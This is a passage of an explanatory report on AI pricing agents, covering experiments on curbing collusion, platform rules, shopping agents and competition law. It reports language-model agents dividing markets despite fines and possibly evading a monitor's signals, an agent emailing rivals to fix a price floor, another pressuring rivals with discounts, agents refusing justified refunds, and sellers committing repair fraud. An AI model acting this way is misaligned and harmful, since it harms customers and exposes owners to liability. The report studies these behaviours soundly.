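In simulated markets, penalties that cut into profit have reduced collusion more reliably than written instructions. Online platforms can push prices down by showing shoppers the cheapest sellers, though a cartel can survive the simplest version of the rule. Buyers' own agents help most where sellers already compete. Giving a seller's agent a longer time horizon may make it treat customers better but also charge them more.

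### Banning collusion in the prompt

The easiest remedy for an owner to try is a written ban on collusion in the AI's prompt. *Institutional AI* tests this in Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms can avoid competing by making one product each. The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. They ran 90 simulations with no rule, 90 with the written ban, and 90 with a monitoring program that penalised firms for dividing the market. They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms had specialised than competing firms would.

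| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the worst grade | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Pairs of Grok agents divided the market less with the ban (2.40) than without it (3.20), but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided it more (3.60 with the ban, 2.93 without).

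The monitoring program used fixed thresholds and no language model. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort shut it out of the market for a few rounds. Every round, each firm read a notice explaining its status and how to return to good standing.

A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In this market, colluding by dividing the products raises each firm's profit by 356 per round, to 1,800. The lowest fine would take 630 of that, so it deters only a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. The highest fine deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 20% of rounds.

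The firms kept trying despite the penalties. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run. It also looked for much the same signs of specialisation that the researchers used to grade the runs, so some firms may have learned to avoid showing those signs without competing harder. The main results do not include the prices customers paid, and part of the fall in profit may be the fines themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents respond to penalties than that customers gained from them.

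### Making high prices less profitable

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed in the standard market with either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt from Fish and colleagues. Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each combination.

| | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
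|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The hidden penalty grew with how far above the competitive price a seller had charged and for how long. The agents never learned that it existed and saw only a lower profit figure. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they suspected a regulator. By the end, the penalty took only about 5% of profit from sellers with the profit prompt, because their prices had fallen close to the competitive level.

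The third seller lowered prices most, although its own prices averaged about 1.47 and were not especially low. But as Garra acknowledges, this remedy requires someone to open and run a real shop. The hidden penalty requires knowing the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the demand formula, but no city or delivery app has that figure for a coffee on a particular street.

Garra's warning removed more than half of the excess under the profit prompt, while the ban in *Institutional AI* had almost no effect. Keppo and colleagues' instruction against collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices almost to cost. An owner can't easily tell in advance which of these results to expect, and one who profits from high prices has little reason to find out.

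Suppliers of pricing software can raise prices without meaning to. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people built pricing programs on a dashboard, and the programs then competed. The experiment added features common in commercial tools, such as warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these features raised market prices because people chose higher starting prices and more cooperative rules. A supplier could leave them out, but the shops that pay for its software may like them.

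### Showing shoppers the cheapest sellers

A platform such as a delivery app decides which shops its users see, so it can reward low prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) analyses a simple rule that shows shoppers only the sellers with the lowest prices. In the standard market with four sellers, a price cut of 0.01 normally wins a shop about 3% more customers. If the app shows only the cheapest shop, the same cut can win every customer.

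When shops compete, the rule drives prices down to cost but gives buyers fewer products to choose from. Without the rule, the average buyer's benefit at the competitive price is 1.02. With it, the benefit rises to 1.28 if the app shows three of the four shops and to 1.18 if it shows two. If the app shows only one, the benefit falls to about 1.00, because many buyers would have preferred another shop's product. Shops that sell at cost also have nothing left to pay the rent, so in practice some would close or leave the app.

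The rule fails if the sellers are patient enough to collude despite it. They can all charge the same price and let the app choose among them at random, so that each gets a turn. With one shop on display, the monopoly price falls from 2.05 to 1.80, but the average buyer's benefit also falls, from 0.36 to 0.29. The rule makes collusion harder to sustain, raising the minimum discount factor four sellers need from 0.56 to 0.75. But an agent that reprices daily and expects to trade for a month has a discount factor well above 0.75.

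Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that protects a shop after it cuts its price. The shop keeps its place on display as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount, say 0.30. Suppose four shops take turns on display at a price of 1.80, which earns each an average of 0.14 per period. If one cuts its price to win the place, under the simple rule the others could retaliate the next day by dropping almost to cost, and it would earn next to nothing. Under the second rule, it can charge 1.30 and stay on display, because a rival would have to sell below the cost of 1 to displace it. It then earns 0.28 in every period, twice its share of the cartel's profit. Every member can gain this way, however patient it is, so the cartel collapses.

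The researchers tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning programs with a discount factor of 0.95. The table shows changes relative to a market with neither rule. The simple rule applied to all shoppers. The figures for the second rule come from its best setting, in which a few shoppers still saw both sellers.

| | Price | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, standard market | −7% | −7% |
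| Second rule, standard market | −18% | +25% |
| Simple rule, nearly identical goods | −8% | +35% |
| Second rule, nearly identical goods | −15% | +75% |

The second rule worked much less well when every shopper saw only one seller. Johnson and colleagues suspect that a program with no customers learns little from changing its price, since it earns nothing either way. The 2023 version of *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* concludes that helping buyers may require rules that take past prices into account and treat sellers unequally. Sellers that lose their place to a favoured rival may well object.

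Platforms also have to want lower prices. Many take a percentage of each sale, and in the four-seller market, showing three shops that price at cost instead of four that charge the competitive price would cut total sales revenue by about 24%. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale would gain about 1%, because slightly more people would buy. The *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (2023) shows that a platform charging a percentage fee can gain from such rules when sellers' costs are high, since prices without a rule may then be too high even for the platform. Lower prices could also attract more shoppers. But in the standard two-seller market, a platform charging a percentage fee would recover the income it loses under the second rule only if each 1% gain in buyers' benefit brought in about 2% more shoppers.

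Other platform tools can do harm. In a simulation by Hickok (2024), buyers' benefit fell by 31% when a platform used its private information about demand to recommend prices to sellers with pricing algorithms. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that a ranking can promote the wrong sellers if it ignores what they charge elsewhere. For example, a café might cut its prices in an app to climb the ranking while charging more at the counter.

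### Agents that shop for buyers

Buyers can use agents too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which agents acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, the businesses were Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, and got no value from a meal unless the restaurant provided all of them. The customers' agents had to search for restaurants, ask about prices and amenities, and pay for an order.

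GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when given the three best matches to choose from. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading companies' models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking its amenities.

AI models made worse choices when given longer lists of restaurants. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the restaurants listed. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a faster reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may shop more carefully. If they don't, a café's agent will gain more by replying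 within a second than by charging less. A platform could remove that advantage by holding offers for a minute and delivering them together.

Even a perfect shopping agent might not bring prices down. It compares every shop, so customers become more willing to leave for a cheaper rival. In the standard market, this corresponds to a lower differentiation parameter μ. When Johnson and colleagues lowered μ from 0.25 to 0.05, the competitive price for two sellers fell from 1.47 to 1.10. But the monopoly price fell only from 1.93 to 1.89, and the Q-learning programs charged slightly more, 1.74 instead of 1.68. Although careful shoppers make undercutting more profitable, they also make a price war more costly for the sellers.

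*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows in theory how an accurate assistant can leave some buyers worse off. In the model, buyers choose between two products and pay too much attention to either price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms. The assistant knows what each buyer wants and honestly recommends the two best products for that person.

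Suppose a buyer would value the best of three coffee machines at $100, the middle one at $70 and the basic one at $20, but gives quality only 60% of its proper weight when price stands out. A website sells the best machine for $50 and the basic one for $8. The best machine's extra $80 of quality feels like $48, more than the extra $42 it costs, so the buyer chooses it and gains $50. Then an assistant finds the middle machine at another shop for $26, and competition lowers the best machine's price to $48. The assistant ranks the best machine first and the middle one second, but the best machine's extra $30 of quality feels like only $18, and it costs $22 more. The buyer therefore chooses the middle machine and gains $44, $6 less than before, even though the best machine has become cheaper.

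An assistant can also weaken competition between sellers. Suppose the website sells the best and middle machines, and the assistant can find the basic one elsewhere. The assistant shows the middle machine beside the best one to buyers who care about quality, and beside the basic one to those who don't. The maker of the middle machine can charge only one price. If it cut that price enough to win the buyers who don't care about quality, it would earn less on every sale to those who do, so it may give up the first group and keep its price high. The maker of the best machine then faces less price competition, and both machines can end up with higher prices than they had without the assistant.

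Guo and colleagues find that an agent that picks the product itself avoids the first problem, because the buyer no longer compares a pair. But the agent can raise prices in another way if it replaces buyers who pay too much attention to price. Those buyers hold prices down, and an agent that gives quality its full weight lets sellers of better products charge more. The model has only three products and assumes that the agent knows its user's preferences perfectly, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would.

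### Should an owner give an agent a longer horizon?

A longer horizon can improve service but also sustain high prices. Suppose a café's agent can save $4 by refusing a justified refund to a regular who brings in 50 cents of profit a day and would never come back. If the agent's daily discount factor is δ, the lost trade is worth 0.5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. This is at least $4 when

δ ≥ 4 ÷ (4 + 0.5)

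or about 0.89. The next table compares this with what four shops in the standard market need to sustain the monopoly price.

| | Daily discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Pay the $4 refund | 0.89 |
| Hold the monopoly price, repricing daily | 0.56 |
| Hold the monopoly price, repricing weekly | 0.92 |

If the shops reprice every day, any agent patient enough to pay the refund is also patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. If they reprice once a week, an agent with a discount factor between 0.89 and 0.92 would pay the refund but be too impatient to hold the monopoly price. That range is too narrow to aim for, especially since Fish and colleagues' sentence about preferring earlier profit did not change prices. Agents in that range could also hold prices between the competitive and monopoly levels.

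The range is wider where customers are worth more or refunds are smaller. If the regular brought in $4 of profit a day, a factor of 0.5 would be enough for the agent to pay the refund, and four shops that reprice daily would need a slightly higher factor to hold the monopoly price. For a vending machine whose customers are mostly passing through, a longer horizon does little to get refunds paid and may still raise prices. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, buyers did worse as the programs became more patient, with or without the simple display rule.

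### Counting refunds, complaints and repeat custom

An owner can instead keep the agent's horizon short and include the treatment of customers in its goal. If the agent's score falls by $5 whenever it refuses a justified refund, even a short-sighted agent will pay a $4 refund. Unlike a longer horizon, this penalty doesn't make a price war look more costly to the agent. No published experiment seems to have tested goals that count refunds, complaints or repeat purchases among competing AI-run businesses, so the case for them is theoretical.

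Someone has to decide which refunds are justified. If the agent decides, it can dismiss a defect as normal product variation, as some agents in the Vending-Bench markets did. If every refused request counts against the agent, customers can ask for money they aren't owed, and the early shops showed how easily people can talk an agent into giving things away. Disputes recorded by a payment company would be harder for either side to manipulate, though they would miss customers who give up. An agent could also reduce its complaints by making it harder to complain.

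Rewarding repeat custom affects prices as well as service. Suppose each sale in the standard four-seller market adds 0.10 to an agent's score, as a rough allowance for the chance that the customer returns. The agent then prices as if each unit cost 0.90 instead of 1. If only one owner adds this bonus, that shop charges 1.26 instead of 1.33 and loses about 4% of its current profit, which later sales to returning customers may well make up. If all four owners add it, the competitive price falls to 1.23 and each shop's current profit falls by about 30%. The monopoly price falls by only about 0.02, so the bonus helps customers little if the agents collude.

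The closest experiment, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), concerns services such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Language-model sellers cheated almost always or almost never, depending on their objective. Fraud was often close to 100% when they were told to be self-interested or given no objective. Markets were by far the most efficient when the sellers' objective included other people's outcomes. Sellers told to dislike unequal outcomes charged 5.2 to 5.8, about as much as human sellers in an earlier experiment, while competition drove the other sellers' prices down to between 2.7 and 4.7. An owner who tells an agent to dislike unequal outcomes may therefore lose customers who compare only prices, since they can't tell whether a cheaper garage is doing the repair they need.

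## What does competition law do when nobody agreed to anything?

Competition law in the United States and Europe bans rivals from agreeing on prices, but shops that each arrive at the same high price on their own generally break no law. If two shops' agents email each other about a minimum price, the shops have probably broken the law. The law is less clear when shops rent their agents from the same supplier, and two American appeals courts have recently treated such cases differently.

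### Why a high price alone is legal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts take this to require an agreement of some kind, or a "meeting of minds", an older phrase that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). Once a plaintiff proves that rivals agreed on prices, they cannot defend themselves by arguing that the prices were reasonable. The EU's Article 101 and the UK's Competition Act 1998 also cover "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a definite agreement. But concerted practices still require some contact between the firms, and the EU's highest court accepts that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do.

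The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the standard reason for this gap in 1962. Suppose two cafés both charge $4 because each knows the other would match a cut by noon. A judge who wanted to stop this would have to order the owners to ignore what they know, or set the price of coffee. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who avoid cutting prices because they expect each other to do the same have in effect agreed, and that penalties would give them a reason to stop. Turner's view largely prevailed. His argument is weaker when software sets the prices, because a judge can order an owner to change the program's goal or the data it receives.

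Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, argue in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that current law has difficulty dealing with purely automated collusion. In their simulation, language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so.

### When the agents write to each other

In the vending simulation described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed by email that no one sell a drink below $2.15, and its rivals agreed. Between real shops, those emails would be direct evidence of a cartel. Sol's cut to $2.14 would not excuse Sol, because American courts treat prices as fixed once rivals have agreed on them, even if they later cheat.

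Being small gives a business little protection either. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined Trod, a small online seller of posters, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon. The two used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Trod's managing director accepted a five-year ban from running companies.

An agent that doesn't respond to a proposal to coordinate prices can expose its owner to liability. In the Eturas case, also from 2016, a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they objected, reported it or gave other evidence that they had not. An agent that receives a proposal for a price floor should therefore refuse in writing and tell its owner.

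The owner may say that she agreed to nothing and never saw the emails. American courts have rejected that defence when an employee broke the law. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction for joining a boycott of suppliers, even though its purchasing agent had acted against company instructions. An AI agent is not an employee, so the precedent doesn't settle the matter. But most American states have adopted a law under which two programs can form a contract without a person reviewing the terms, and a plaintiff could argue that programs can form a cartel in the same way.

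The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are clearer, treating a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, like an employee, and holding the firm liable for what the algorithm does. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view outside competition law in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about fares.

If the agent counts as an outside contractor, the owner has more grounds to contest liability. In a Latvian case about catering bids, a consultant had used one company's bid to prepare two rivals' bids. The EU's highest court held that a company is liable for such a contractor's collusion if it directed the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Several published tests have now shown agents forming cartels, so an owner who tells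 an agent to do whatever it takes will find it harder to claim that she could not have foreseen one.

An owner who knew nothing is more likely to be sued for damages than charged with a crime, since American prosecutors would normally have to prove that she knowingly joined a conspiracy. The damages can still be ruinous, because American courts triple them.

### RealPage and its landlords

The US government's case against RealPage, which makes the rent-setting software described earlier, did not depend on landlords talking to each other. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes two kinds of alleged agreement. In the first, each landlord gave RealPage private data to use in setting rival landlords' rents. In the second, each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its pricing by using the software as designed.

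No court ruled on whether that was illegal, because RealPage settled. The main terms, in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), are the following:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use other owners' private data when it recommends a rent.
- It may learn from such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. It may not pick out geographic effects more local than a whole state.
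- If the software limits how far a recommendation can move in a day, the user must be able to set the limit, and it must be the same for rises and falls.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them.
- A monitor, whom RealPage pays, checks compliance for three years and can inspect the code.

In May 2026, a federal judge approved the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, *United States DOJ settles RealPage case*, 2025). Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, called it a sham. He told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing".

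The experiments in earlier sections support part of his objection, since language-model sellers have kept prices up using only each other's posted prices. Calder-Wang and Kim found joint pricing but could not establish how it came about. If private data caused it, the settlement would probably lower rents.

Renters sued separately. Their settlements with RealPage and landlords created a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has since approved the settlements. They cover rent paid over seven years, but if Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of the monthly overcharge is right, the fund equals less than four months of overcharges.

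A group of states has told the court that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not end their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

### Two sets of hotels, one pricing program

The two appeals court rulings concern the same vendor, Cendyn, whose software recommends room rates to hotels. Guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and, separately, casino-hotels in Atlantic City. District judges dismissed both cases before the guests could obtain internal documents. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the Las Vegas dismissal, and on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case.

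Both sets of guests originally alleged what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, each hotel's contract with it is a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels forms the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts. On appeal, the Las Vegas guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other and argued that the separate contracts together had raised prices. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, answered that buying advice from the same firm as a rival does not reduce a hotel's incentive to compete, and compared the vendor to a tax adviser.

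| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate contracts raised prices | Hotels agreed to price through the software |
| Did guests allege that the vendor pooled hotels' private data? | No | Yes |
| Hotels' alleged 90% acceptance of recommendations | May reflect trust or convenience | Suggests an agreement |
| Higher rates, emptier rooms | Ordinary pursuit of profit | Against each hotel's own interest unless rivals did the same |
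| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The first two rows largely explain the different results. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if the vendor had shared hotels' confidential information, and that an agreement among the hotels to follow the vendor's recommendations would harm competition. The next two rows show a real difference in attitude, because the judges drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. The lawyers Goerlich, Powell and colleagues describe a potential conflict between the circuits in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026). In April, before the second ruling, the Supreme Court had declined to hear the Las Vegas case.

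To avoid dismissal without direct proof of an agreement, the Atlantic City guests needed to show that the hotels had acted in parallel and to offer further signs that the hotels had not acted independently. They alleged that most of the hotels raised their average rates after 2017, with increases of about $15 to $60 a night by 2019, while occupancy fell. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. The guests also quoted a former executive of the vendor who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

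The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation but collusion for the hotels' failure to cut rates. That seems too strong, because a hotel that expects its rivals to match any cut may keep its rates up without any agreement, which is the parallel pricing the law allows. One of the six hotels, Hard Rock, showed no clear trend in its rates, and its occupancy mostly rose. The allegation of pooled data therefore matters a great deal. The judges accepted the guests' allegations only to let the case continue, so the guests still have to prove them.

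The two rulings suggest that it is fairly safe for a small shop to rent the same model as the café across the street if the supplier keeps each shop's records separate. The legal risk grows if the supplier combines the shops' private sales data and each owner knows that rivals are sharing theirs too. AI-run businesses also raise a question that Bea expressly left open, which is whether handing binding pricing decisions to an outside firm restrains trade. The hotels could override the software, but nobody approves each price in an AI-run business, although the owner can usually change the agent's instructions or switch it off.

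### What the new state laws change

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, bans businesses in every industry from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which includes any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private, so an agent that reads prices on a rival's website could qualify if another shop uses the same agent. The law does not affect a firm's own proprietary tools, according to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

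Silent collusion remains legal under this ban, because a plaintiff must still show an agreement. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use rivals' private data. The bigger change may be that a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should reach the stage where plaintiffs can examine the software.

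AB 325 also bans coercing someone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. This could matter for agents like Claude Opus 5, which in the vending simulation offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It is unclear whether threatening to withdraw a discount would count as coercion.

New York's law is stricter but covers only rented homes. Since 15 December 2025, it has treated a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that combines data from several owners. Nobody has to prove that the landlords had any other understanding.

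### Two proposals for silent collusion

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law ban pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices, whether or not the algorithms' owners communicated. Investigators can't read a manager's mind to find such a plan, but they can read a program's code or feed it invented market data and see how it responds. To decide what to ban, Harrington suggested letting programs collude in a laboratory and looking for features that appear when they collude but not when they compete.

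Punishment is hard to tell from ordinary competition. In the standard two-seller market, if a rival cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.73, a seller that cares only about this period's profit should lower its own from about 1.66 to 1.58, a drop about 40% as large. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents eventually matched only about a fifth of a rival's lasting cut, yet they earned close to the monopoly profit. A test for harsh retaliation would probably clear them. Investigators can also read the reasons that many language models write down, though an agent's notes may leave out part of its reasoning.

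Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in 2024 to audit a seller's results instead of its strategy. The regulator would use the seller's price and sales records to estimate its swap regret, which is low if other prices would not have earned the seller much more, given what its rivals charged. A seller with low swap regret would pass, and the regulator would need no evidence of communication or intent.

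In the standard four-seller market, a seller charging the competitive price passes the audit, while one charging the monopoly price fails because it would have earned far more by undercutting. Sellers that overcharge by mistake would also fail, like Lee's Gemini agents that kept their price at 3.00.

A seller could cheat by exaggerating its costs. To make the monopoly price of 2.05 look like its best choice, it would have to claim that each unit costs about 1.74 instead of 1. Hartline and Zhang acknowledged this weakness in later work with Chang Wang, and suggested limiting the costs a seller may claim to a reasonable range for its trade. For a café, invoices for beans and milk would help to set that range.

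The audit could also fail the wrong shop. In the earlier example of a slow shop and a fast one, the fast shop passes. The slow shop fails because it would have earned more at a lower price if the fast shop's price had stayed the same. But the fast shop would have reacted immediately, so the slow shop's choice was sensible.

Small shops may also have too few sales to audit. Suppose a café sells 10 coffees a day at one price and would sell 11 at a slightly lower one. With ordinary random variation, it would need about 84 days at each price before the difference was statistically significant at the usual standard. A shop with 1,000 sales a day could detect the same 10% difference in about two days.

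### Could a small owner afford to comply?

The government's proposed settlement with Pinnacle, one of the landlords in the RealPage case, gives an idea of what full compliance involves. Under the September 2026 proposal, if Pinnacle wants to use another vendor's pricing software, the vendor must certify that it does not use competitors' private data. Pinnacle also needs a compliance officer, staff training and annual audits. These terms suit one of the largest apartment managers in the United States but would overwhelm Andon Market, which had about $25,000 in sales in roughly its first four months. A $5,000 legal review would have cost it a fifth of that.

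Suppliers could do much of this work more cheaply. If a supplier serving 1,000 shops paid $50,000 to have its software certified, the cost would be $50 per shop. But certifying how the software handles data would not stop an agent from emailing a neighboring shop about a price floor. The supplier would also have to block such messages, or at least save them and alert the owner.

Large penalties may do little to make small owners careful. A companion law to AB 325 allows California to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025). That is about 40 times what Andon Market had taken in, and a shop that size would close before it could pay. Because AB 325 covers distributors of a common pricing algorithm as well as users, the state can also pursue the supplier, which has more money and can change the software in every shop at once.
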